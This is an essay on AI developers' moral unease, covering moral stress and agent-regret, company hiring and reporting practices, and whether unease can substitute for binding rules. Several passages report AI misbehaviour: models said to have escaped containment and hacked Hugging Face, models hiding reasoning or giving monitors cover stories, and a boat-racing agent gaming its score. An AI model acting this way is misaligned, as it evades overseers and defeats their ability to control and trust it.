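# Moral unease among AI developers and its effect on company decisions

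## What moral unease is and how it differs from a constraint

Moral unease is the troubled feeling of someone who suspects that their work is wrong or could contribute to serious harm. Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence say they feel it, including some at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models of their time. Some companies hire people who feel this unease. These companies also speak about it openly and offer it as a reason to trust them. People disagree about whether it improves the companies' decisions and whether it can replace a rule that binds a company.

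Imagine that on a Friday afternoon, a researcher at one of these companies reads the last test results for a model the company plans to release. In a handful of runs, the model gave useful help with something it should have refused, and nobody knows why. The fault may be trivial, but she thinks the model may be dangerous. She will take part in the launch meeting on Monday morning.

Her feeling over the weekend is moral unease. What she does on Monday also depends on her moral seriousness, a settled readiness to think hard about a moral question and make sacrifices to act on the answer. *Moral Seriousness* (1970), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, starts with a person who stands by moral principles despite obstacles, and contrasts him with a "morally frivolous" person who drops or modifies his principles whenever they threaten his interests. It also considers whether such steadfastness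 might be mere obstinacy. The philosopher Thomas Pogge asks for more than steadfastness. In an answer quoted by a reader of AskPhilosophers, he says that a person who is serious about morality has to work their moral judgments into a coherent whole, find out what it implies for their own life, and make a real effort to live by it.

Taking a decision seriously does not guarantee the right answer. Lu observes in *Getting Serious about Seriousness* that someone can take music very seriously and still be tone-deaf, and a researcher can likewise think hard, give something up and still misread the test results. Seriousness and unease can also occur separately. One of the researcher's colleagues might sleep soundly, vote against the release and lose a bonus for it, while another might lie awake until Monday and then vote yes because the launch matters to his career.

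### Moral stress and moral distress

Two narrower terms describe moral unease at work. *Moral Stress* (Reynolds, Owens and Rubenstein, 2012) defines moral stress as a psychological state, marked by anxiety and unrest, that comes from being unsure whether one can meet one's moral obligations. According to the paper, this uncertainty arises when a manager faces competing claims on limited resources, either from several groups of people or from several of the manager's own roles. The effect depends on how attentive the manager is to the moral side of those claims. The researcher on Friday fits this description well. Her team has spent months on the model and customers are waiting for it, but it may harm strangers. She also has two roles, as an employee and as a scientist whose name is on the test report.

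Andrew Jameton, a philosopher, introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics for situations in which someone knows what ought to be done, but "institutional constraints" make it nearly impossible to do. *Moral Distress in Bioethics and Business Ethics* (Michaelson, Jameton and Liaschenko, 2026) explains that he was contrasting it with moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which principles apply or even what the problem is, and with moral dilemmas, in which two clear principles demand incompatible acts. One of Jameton's examples is a nurse who believes that a physician has not properly told a patient about the risks of a caesarean, but finds that hospital customs make it hard to stop and say so.

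If the researcher works through the weekend, concludes that the release would be wrong, argues against it on Monday and loses, her stress has turned into distress, but she may still be mistaken about the release. As Michaelson et al. note, the "knowledge" in Jameton's definition may be only a conviction, which can be wrong.

Writers use these terms differently. *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?* (Fourie, 2017) describes how later writers widened Jameton's term "moral distress" to include distress caused by moral uncertainty. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri et al., 2025), a study of moral stress in a city administration, treats moral distress as the nursing literature's name for moral stress. Keeping the terms separate is useful in practice, though, because a researcher in doubt needs time and better tests, while one whose manager has overruled her needs an ally with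 more power than she has.

An outsider may also find it hard to tell distress from what Michaelson and colleagues call "moral rationalization," in which a person knows what is right and could do it, but wants something else and finds reasons to excuse it. If the model goes out on Tuesday, the people who approved it may have been distressed, or they may have been rationalizing. Michaelson and colleagues concede that they cannot test which explanation is true even of the famous business scandals they discuss.

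### Guilt, anxiety and agent-regret

Unease also differs by when it arises and whether the person was at fault. Before the meeting, the researcher's feeling is mostly what Kurth (2015), in *Moral Anxiety and Moral Agency*, calls moral anxiety, an unpleasant response to uncertainty about whether a moral decision is correct. The decision may be past or future, so the term is slightly broader than worry about the future. For example, someone deciding whether to put a mother with Alzheimer's in a nursing home, after promising never to do so, feels anxious, reconsiders what the promise meant and asks a friend for advice. Kurth argues that people should cultivate this emotion because it prompts them to deliberate and look for information.

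He distinguishes moral unease from other anxieties that can feel much the same. Social anxiety is about how others will judge one's standing, and it tends to make people cautious and deferential. Anxiety about punishment leads them to make amends. The distinction matters because a nervous researcher may be worried about the model or about annoying the head of product, and the two fears lead her to act in opposite ways.

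Guilt is what a person feels about something she has done and believes was wrong. If a developer skims a model's test results, approves the model, and later admits to herself that she was careless, she feels guilt, and she has grounds for it even if the model never hurts anyone.

Now suppose she tests the model thoroughly, finds nothing and votes in good faith to release it. A month later, someone uses it to injure people in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. She was not at fault, but she will still feel differently about it from a stranger who reads about it in the news. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret" in his essay "Moral Luck", which the website Information Philosopher reproduces. His best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that even a passenger beside him in the cab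 does not. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by moving him towards the passenger's point of view, but Williams thought they would have some doubt about a driver who moved there too easily. A person can feel agent-regret about any of their own past actions, not only those that caused harm without fault, if they think they might have acted otherwise.

Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that guilt involves fault but agent-regret need not. Other philosophers, including Blackburn and Wallace, hold that a person who feels agent-regret must think that they were, or might have been, at fault. If they are right, the careful researcher's pain is really a suspicion that she was not careful enough. Wojtowicz replies that the lorry driver can readily affirm that he drove safely and still feel agent-regret.

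He adds that people can regret doing something without regretting the result. A rifleman in a firing squad may believe that the convict deserved to die and still regret being the one who killed him. By the same reasoning, a researcher can regret her part in releasing a dangerous model even if she is certain that a rival would have released an equally dangerous one.

Another case in Williams's essay is close to hers. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with serious claims on him in order to make art. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Even if he does, the people he abandoned may have good reason to reproach him. Someone who helps to release a risky model in the hope of great benefits makes a similar bet, but one that could harm far more people.

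### What makes something a constraint

The "institutional constraints" in Jameton's definition are obstacles to doing right. In governance, a constraint is instead a rule, veto, deadline or outside authority that binds a decision whether or not anyone feels uneasy about it. Somebody sets it before the decision comes up, someone other than the decision-maker can enforce it, and it is hard to revoke. Each of these three features is a matter of degree, as five examples show.

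| | Set in advance | Someone else can enforce it | Costly to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worried CEO | No | No | No |
| A company value, such as "safety comes first" | Yes, in general terms | Hardly: leaders decide what it means | Little: they can reinterpret it |
| A published company policy | Yes, sometimes with exact thresholds | Partly: staff and outsiders can object to a breach | Somewhat: a public retreat damages trust |
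| An outside evaluator with a veto | Yes | Yes | It depends on whether the company can dismiss the evaluator |
| A statute | Yes | Yes, through regulators or courts | Yes: the company cannot repeal it |

The worried CEO ranks lowest on the scale, however sincere the worry, because it may fade within months or the board may replace the CEO with someone calmer. The published policy is the hardest to place because everyone can cite it, unlike a feeling, but the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it.

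Whether something counts as a constraint also depends on whose decision it is. The CEO's "no" binds the researcher and the rest of the launch team, but not the CEO, who can reverse it a week later. Constraints need not favour caution. A contract that obliges the company to deliver the model by Monday also has all three features. A statute can be badly drafted, or address the wrong danger, and still be just as binding.

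### From feeling to decision

The researcher's unease can affect the launch only if she notices the problem, she speaks up, the people in charge hear her, and they change the decision.

Following earlier work, Rattay and colleagues divide ethical sensitivity into recognition (seeing that there is an ethical problem), particularisation (understanding the situation that produces it) and judgment (deciding what to do about it). The researcher might dismiss the odd runs as noise, which is a failure of recognition. She might see that something is wrong but be unable to trace it, because software teams divide their work into modules and it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. Or she might understand the problem but not know what to do. Motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one has an interest in reaching, can interfere with all three, particularly if she owns shares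 in the company.

Speaking up at work is risky. Jameton drew the idea of moral distress from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which a dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave, protest or stay loyal. When leaving and protesting both look too dangerous, people stay and keep quiet. Michaelson and colleagues describe how sales staff at the American bank Wells Fargo saw that colleagues who challenged impossible targets sometimes lost their jobs, and kept opening accounts that customers had not asked for. People who do speak up may also soften their objections. When Sherron Watkins warned the head of the energy company Enron in 2001 about its hidden debts, her memo included the option of cleaning up "quietly" if the chance of discovery was low enough.

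Her warning also illustrates the next break, where someone raises a concern but it doesn't get a hearing. She sent the warning anonymously in August, and when no one addressed it, she sent it again under her own name. Enron was bankrupt by December. A warning can go unheard for more ordinary reasons, such as reaching a manager who has no authority over the launch or coming late on a long meeting agenda.

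Finally, the people in charge may agree with the concern and go ahead anyway, perhaps because they have promised investors a date or fear that a competitor will release first. They may also make a minor change that doesn't affect the launch, such as revising a paragraph in the safety documentation. But sometimes a concern does lead to action. In 1978 William Campbell, a scientist at the drug company Merck, saw that a parasitic disease which can blind people resembled a cattle disease for which Merck had a remedy. He took the idea to Roy Vagelos, the head of the company's research laboratories, who funded the work although the patients could not pay for the drug. Michaelson and his co-authors remark that it is easier to imagine Vagelos refusing. Vagelos had the power to act on Campbell's concern and was willing to use it, but no rule obliged him to do so.

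A constraint acts directly on the company's decision. If an outside evaluator with a veto finds a fault, the launch stops even if no one at the company feels uneasy. But the evaluator has to find the fault, and may do so only because a worried employee mentioned it.

### Four views and where they part

Some people regard unease as a safeguard because those who stay worried look harder for danger and stop sooner. Advocates of "chronic unease" (a manager's lasting wariness about risk even when nothing has gone wrong) make the same argument about industrial safety. Others think unease takes the place of constraints, because staff and the public accept a company's visible worry instead of demanding a rule that binds it. A third group considers unease a poor guide to decisions, since the strength of a feeling is a bad measure of how likely or serious a harm is. A fourth holds that people who believe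 their work is seriously wrong should refuse it or leave, and that feeling bad about it does not excuse carrying on.

One person might hold two of these views. The views differ on three questions: whether guilt and worry make people choose more carefully or merely make them feel better, what changed at AI companies when unease conflicted with commercial pressure, and whether binding rules weaken conscience or depend on it.

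## How AI companies treat the unease of their staff

A company can respond to the moral unease of its staff in at least five ways. It can hire people who feel it, have its leaders voice it, give employees a procedure for reporting it, leave each person to deal with it alone, or discourage it. One company may do several of these at once. The clearest cases of hiring for unease and of leaders voicing it come from Anthropic. Evidence on reporting procedures and discouragement comes mostly from interviews with people who build more ordinary AI, such as credit models, recommendation systems and healthcare robots.

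### Hiring for it

Every Anthropic applicant who reaches the interview stage has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. Axios' *Scoop* of August 2026, which draws on people familiar with the process, describes two of the questions. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant also remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result.

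Applicants remember the second question differently. Some recall one about a stock crash, and others recall a more general one about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference. Two former employees said that interviewers did not always ask the question, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one." These accounts can all be true if Anthropic added the question to the interview later.

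Both questions test moral seriousness more than unease. A candidate who has never felt uneasy about AI could describe a hard choice well and sincerely accept the loss of the stock. Candidates can also prepare. Some spend thousands of dollars on coaches or on practice interviews with engineers at leading AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Axios. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. Axios does not report whether this person got the job, so it is hard to know how much the answer counts.

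Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to one of Axios' sources. The question has become less hypothetical since Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq, because people find it harder to accept losing stock they already own.

Hiring probably explains only part of the worry inside Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, describes several weeks he spent at the company's headquarters for The New York Times, when it had 160 employees. Many early recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members were among the first people to worry about AI. But Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that many people had arrived sceptical of the long-term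 dangers and became concerned when they saw how quickly the models improved. If he is right, a company that ignored conscience when hiring could still end up with a worried staff.

### Voicing it from the top

Anthropic's leaders also express worry. Amodei told Roose in 2023 that he always worried about the model doing something terrible that the company had failed to notice. One employee said he routinely had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20 percent. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. But Ben Mann, one of the founders, said he was "not too concerned," and Roose came to think that many of Mann's colleagues shared his belief that they could make powerful AI obey human values.

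Roose had expected an optimistic picture of AI and instead found people who wanted to scare him. By the end he found their anxiety reassuring. His reaction shows that a company's visible unease can earn trust, but he could not tell from a few weeks of conversation whether that unease would last under pressure. He also observed that the company's focus on safety had improved its image and given its executives more influence with regulators and lawmakers.

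*Notes on Anthropic* is a journalist's account of many hours at the company's events and with its technical staff. Its author, Manthorpe, thinks the gloom at Anthropic is sincere, comes directly from the top and spreads through the whole organisation. He rejects the idea that the marketing department invented it. He recounts interviewing Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, about AI misleading people. Afterwards, McCain mentioned a former professor who believed that AI would greatly improve the advice people receive. When Manthorpe told him he should have brought that up earlier, McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way."

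One remark is weak evidence about a whole company, but it suggests that staff there may find it easier to voice worry than optimism. That could make their worry less useful in decisions. If everyone speaks gravely about AI in general, colleagues may not notice when someone is unusually alarmed about one test result.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world." In September 2026, he told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to two attendees cited in a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted. He also said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. That weekend Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported. Altman's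 offer to his staff expressed concern but did not commit OpenAI to slow down alone, because it depended on what rivals did.

### When staff go further than their leaders

The staff meeting took place the week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. His views did not surprise his former colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, and another said it was good that Coxon had "[taken] the group chat public."

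A dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described similar conversations to The New York Times, held in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Many wanted to organise to raise awareness of the risks, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met in the summer to discuss what to do, after OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

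Several employees voiced their fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. The article quotes nobody at Meta by name and has no account from the staff who build Musk's models, so its evidence is weaker for those two companies than for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

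Much of this happened in private, even though the companies' own leaders were saying that AI was dangerous. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. He has an interest in describing the change as a "dam break," but his explanation fits a workplace where it is acceptable to express general worry but not to make a specific demand to stop. Some workers responded by forming the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition and encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

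By late November the disagreement with executives was more open. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Their reasons were partly technical. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher thought that models that were actually smarter than people would be able to trick them.

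Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Both companies answered Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company addressed the complaint that executives are out of touch, though that is hard to rebut in a statement to a reporter.

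The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large majority or a vocal minority. People who are content with their executives also have less reason to call a journalist. Executives may know things about rivals or finances that researchers do not, and researchers may understand the test results better. Even so, the complaints are striking because they came from Anthropic, which asks applicants about their conscience and whose chief executive often talks about the dangers. Some of the uneasy people it hired were still not convinced that the leadership judged the danger as they did.

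### Routing it into a reporting channel

A reporting procedure can at least require someone to write a concern down and decide what to do next, whereas talking about it obliges no one to act. Rattay and colleagues observed one such procedure in a European city administration. The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data and then developed an ethics toolkit for its technical teams. One researcher joined two teams for five weeks, attended meetings online for several months around the visit, and conducted interviews. The paper focuses on the team that kept using the toolkit, a group with five core members.

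In each workshop, a team gathers around a large poster and specifies what its project is for and whom it serves. The team answers questions that connect the project to the manifesto's values, rates itself on each value and lists the risks where it scores badly. It then chooses ways to reduce those risks and writes a brief to hang beside its desks. Tanya, the ethics expert who ran the workshops (all names are fictional), wanted to give people a place to raise lingering doubts, because they had no other meeting for this.

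The team also appointed a data scientist called Nadine as its "Ethics Owner" to keep the work going. She turned ideas from the workshops into items on the backlog, the list from which the team picked its tasks every three weeks, because anything not on it would not get done. When the team decided to plan for users with more complicated accessibility needs, she added that a designer should take part, since she worried that somebody would forget. This succeeded in turning a vague concern into a scheduled task, and her colleagues appreciated it. But Nadine disliked her title, which she said felt heavy, and she ended up making many of the moral judgments for the team.

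The procedure worked less well when a concern went beyond what the team could decide. In one project, the team trained a model to measure the usable width of pavements to help people in wheelchairs. They realised that the same model could help officials fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flowerpots without making the pavements any more accessible. They made extra efforts to prevent misuse, but Paul, an AI specialist, still wondered whether they should have built it. The team also kept asking why senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT and whom it would serve. The city had lawyers to judge whether a project complied with regulations, but nobody responsible for dealing with a project that was legal but still seemed wrong. The project manager said that a manager would ultimately have to sign off on it.

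Rattay and colleagues conclude that the resulting moral stress had "nowhere to go." They see the discomfort as a sign that people took the ethical questions seriously, not that the toolkit failed, and say organisations should expect it and provide support, such as debriefing sessions. An earlier paper, Rattay (2024), cautions that noticing ethical problems does not necessarily lead people to act on them, and can cause emotional overload where action is difficult. The city study looked mainly at emotions rather than project outcomes, so it does not show whether the toolkit made the city's technology better. Staff at a frontier company would face pressures from investors and competitors on top of those the city team felt, although the company could also give its Ethics Owner more power.

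Technology companies have responsible AI teams and ethics reviews. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that companies' policies, daily practices and results often had little to do with one another. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but the workers had little authority and had to rely on persuasion.

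Three features of the companies made it harder for staff to act on their unease. First, managers organised work around launch dates, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only when a model was almost ready and expensive to change. Second, staff had to meet numerical goals, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find proof that slowing the platform down would cost less money than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. Third, frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships staff relied on to persuade others.

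Some ethics workers adapted by changing how they talked. Kate, for example, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Her approach fits a finding in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), which draws on interviews with 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. Widder found that some ethics practices gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. A reporting channel that relies on them will handle a measurable flaw much better than a developer's sense that a product should not exist.

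A channel for raising ethical concerns does not help if people can ignore it. A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, told them he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Leaving it to the individual

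Many developers have no channel for raising ethical concerns. *The Ethical Wisdom of AI Developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) draws on 2022 interviews with 40 developers from around the world in fields such as healthcare, finance and robotics. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model. Ten said they had not, and the interviewer did not ask the other three.

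Griffin and colleagues also asked developers where they had gone for help with an ethical problem, or where they would go if they had never faced one. Fifteen named trusted colleagues or team members and eleven named their managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go. Only four had access to ethics experts, and one would ask the community affected by the system. Nobody mentioned consulting a code of ethics, although nearly a hundred exist for AI. People could give several answers, and some were imagining what they would do, so the figures are only a rough guide to the help developers think they have.

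One robotics researcher worried that their research would eventually put members of their own community out of work. They did not seek advice about this, because the only advice available was how to make the project sound good in a grant proposal. Another researcher had better support. Their company had once avoided collecting data about race but now wanted to check that its products worked equally well for all races. This might mean guessing people's race from other information. An internal policy team wrote guidance on such questions, and researchers could challenge it. When they were in a hurry, they followed it and relied on the policy team "being good."

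*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, an earlier paper on how developers see their own power to act, draws on the same 40 interviews, so it does not independently support these findings. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by reviewing existing studies. It argues that developers feel responsible for more than their formal role covers, but lack a community that can examine their choices and often work in places that make it harder to act on their morals.

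In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. She studied how they experienced and tried to address moral ambivalence, which arises when there are reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. A company cannot resolve that kind of unease by telling developers to do the right thing, because they are already trying to work out what the right thing is.

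*Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, examines how people deal with moral unease when their company leaves it to them. The study drew on 69 interviews from 2018 and 2019, 64 with people who created AI and five with executives. At the time, none of the organisations involved had an established practice for dealing with the consequences of AI. The researchers found two patterns, often in the same person.

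"Bright imagining" usually began with a technical surprise. Barry built a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and was thrilled when it also sorted drugs into groups without being told to. People who had such experiences tended to see AI as a kind of magic and to picture the good it would do. They kept moral questions apart from their technical work. Some avoided whole areas, such as military projects or advertising, and some wanted a button that could switch a system off. Many thought policymakers or ethicists should handle the rest. One of them, Jack, said he might not be working in the field if he let moral questions influence him.

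"Dark imagining" usually began when developers saw their work in a wider setting. Josh, who was building navigation software for a healthcare robot, saw fear in the users' eyes at the first test. He then put making the robot user-friendly ahead of accuracy and performance. Christopher realised during testing that his image model was miscounting pedestrians and bicycles, and began to worry about people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Developers engaged in dark imagining tended to feel personally responsible and to build limits into the product itself. About half of the creators engaged mainly in bright imagining and about 30 percent mainly in dark imagining.

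Hagtvedt and colleagues call these built-in limits "constraints," but the developer who adds one can usually remove it, so these limits would not bind a company as a statute or an outside veto does. The interviewees who asked for regulation were often the less worried ones, partly because it would let them get on with their work, while those who worried more took the problem on themselves. These findings bear on the dispute over whether unease takes the place of outside rules, but the interviews show only how individuals thought about responsibility and took place before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT.

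The study also suggests that companies could raise useful unease at little expense by sending developers to watch people use what they build. I am cautious about this because developers who already worry may be the ones who seek out users, and the accounts are their own recollections. Still, the account of Josh's robot is unusual in this literature because it connects a developer's feeling to a change in a product. Most of these studies record what developers felt and whom they told, but very little about what their companies then decided. They also cover ordinary AI work, mostly before 2024, and not the staff of frontier companies in 2026.

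### Discouraging it

Companies rarely need to forbid their staff to worry. Griffin and colleagues spoke to four developers who had experienced what the paper calls ethical distress. Three of them left their team or company because of it. They said they had nowhere to go for help and could not realistically go public.

One developer had doubts about a model that set how much credit a bank would give people with no credit history. The data showed it lent much less to women than to men. Their boss replied, "Ah, it is what it is." Another had raised questions about several projects, achieved nothing and gained a reputation for being adversarial before changing teams. A data scientist described a company that had made promises to its customers and was short of time, so the discussion moved from what was ethical to how to make the product look good on paper and still release it on schedule. The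 developer who stayed feared that a whistleblower would never find another job, but had successfully worked through other ethical problems with the same team. These four accounts show how distress can drive developers out, but they are too few to show how often it does.

Ali and colleagues found similar fears among people hired to raise ethical concerns. Launch dates and numerical goals affected promotions, so workers could damage their careers by spending time on a concern that might delay a product. Meta's value "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action" encouraged the same priorities. One ethics worker, Sam, said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to discover a serious problem and have to blow the whistle without protection.

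Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often also the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. One such departure can discourage people at other companies, whatever the company intended. The study may understate the fear, because many of the more than 150 professionals its researchers contacted refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. But it may also have attracted people with a grievance.

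Discouragement can also be gradual. Several practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of how professionals experience bias in AI, described exhaustion from arguing for fairness year after year in organisations that rewarded performance and rapid innovation. The study calls this "ethical fatigue," the strain of keeping a moral commitment when others undervalue it or only pretend to share it. It attributes the fatigue to the conflict between people's standards and their employers' incentives, and finds that some people bear more of the burden than others. It recommends building fairness and accountability into the structure of projects so that they don't depend on a few isolated advocates.

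A company that relies on its employees' unease as a safeguard may lose that safeguard if they wear out. Rattay and colleagues warn that employees who have to cope with moral stress alone, without enough power to change anything, may resign themselves to the situation or stop looking for problems. Their managers might then hear fewer complaints and conclude that the work had become safer.

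## The view that unease is a safeguard

People who regard moral unease as a safeguard make four independent arguments. Worried people may notice dangers that nobody has written a rule about. People who expect to feel guilty may work more carefully. Companies in oil and other dangerous industries already want their managers to be uneasy. And if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it may be better for the builders to fear it. Anthropic gives this last argument as its reason for building AI, and its leaders have described their fear at length.

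### What the leaders say

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley in October 2025 that he was "deeply afraid." *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the text of his speech, compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when people turn on the light, they find a real creature instead of a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and that they behave strangely when those goals differ from what people want. He added that they had begun, in a small way, to help build their successors. He also called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and about people's ability to make it work for them.

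Dario Amodei followed on 26 January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay. He wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" and that he could feel "the clock ticking down," but he still thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. He also criticised "doomerism," which he described as a quasi-religious way of talking about AI risk, and said its adherents had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay to Fortune readers more for its remedies than its warnings.

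Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, which dates from the same month, in training to shape the values of its AI model, Claude. The company writes there that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but it still takes full responsibility for its own actions. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it is causing, in case Claude is a being that people can wrong.

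The leaders of Anthropic's main rivals have also expressed fear. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is less personal than Clark's speech, but it makes it harder to distinguish the companies by the fears their leaders express.

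### Noticing what no rule foresaw

A rule can cover only the dangers its writers thought of. The researcher's odd test results may fall below every threshold in her company's policy, in which case her reason to ask for a delay comes from her unease rather than from the policy.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about Claude. It generally prefers to give the model good judgment instead of strict rules, because situations often arise that the rules don't cover, and following rules rigidly can lead to bad results. Amodei applies the same reasoning to law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious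 risks. If he is right, the people closest to the models had to watch for new dangers for several years without much help from rules.

In his speech, Clark gives an example of someone noticing a problem that nobody had planned for. In December 2016, he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, published a video of an AI system playing a boat-racing game. The system was supposed to win the race, but its goal was a high score. It learned to ignore the finish line and circle through a barrel that gave points, hitting walls and setting the boat on fire each time. Amodei thought this showed the central problem of AI safety, which is that a system can pursue the goal people gave it and still do something they never wanted.

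But Amodei does not seem to have been uneasy when he saw this. According to Clark, he said, "I love this boat!" Someone who enjoys finding out how things break may notice as much as someone who fears them, so a company that wants to find unforeseen dangers could also hire curious people.

Anthropic also says rules work better than judgment when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a person's judgment may not be robust, and when others would have an incentive to manipulate the decision without a firm commitment. Anthropic was writing about Claude, but releasing a dangerous model under pressure from investors fits all three. Unease may therefore help the researcher find a new danger without being a good way for her company to decide whether to launch despite it.

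### Taking care to avoid guilt

Suppose a company asks a researcher to sign the safety report for a new model. She could skip the last few tests and nobody would find out. If she expects to blame herself should the model hurt someone, she has a reason to run them anyway. Fear of a regulator gives her no such reason, because the regulator would never know. Guilt could therefore improve work that nobody else can check, including much of safety testing. An outsider can read the final report but cannot easily tell how hard the company looked for problems.

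Unease only works as a safeguard if a developer feels responsible for the result. Clark told his audience that he felt a lot of responsibility for his own role and his company's. In a large company, however, one team trains the model, another tests it and a third sets the launch date, so members of each can sincerely believe that someone else made the dangerous decision. Giving one person responsibility, as the city team did with Nadine, may help.

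Someone who dreads guilt can also avoid it with little effort. A researcher might ask for a different assignment, or decide against running a test because she would have to act on a bad result. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on whether guilt-prone people take more care.

Anthropic does not want Claude to rely on dread, and hopes it will own its mistakes and learn from them without "excessive anxiety" or "self-flagellation." The company observes that a person who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than a self-assured one, because "fear distorts judgment." This is hard to reconcile with Clark's praise of fear unless "appropriate fear" means taking a danger as seriously as the evidence warrants. If it does, the safeguard is moral seriousness, which a person can have while calm, and the unpleasant feeling may add little.

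### Chronic unease in dangerous industries

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, introduced the term "chronic unease" in 1997 as the opposite of complacency. Flin explains in *Enhancing Safety Performance* that Reason worried that people "forget to be afraid" when they go a long time without an accident.

Fruhen's *How to Manage Risks with Chronic Unease* gives an example from air traffic control. Staff tell their supervisor that yesterday they broke the record for arrivals in one hour. One supervisor might congratulate them, but an uneasy one would wonder how much pressure the controllers had put on themselves and whether they now cared more about traffic than safety. The uneasy supervisor has a reason to investigate even though nobody has reported an accident or a broken rule.

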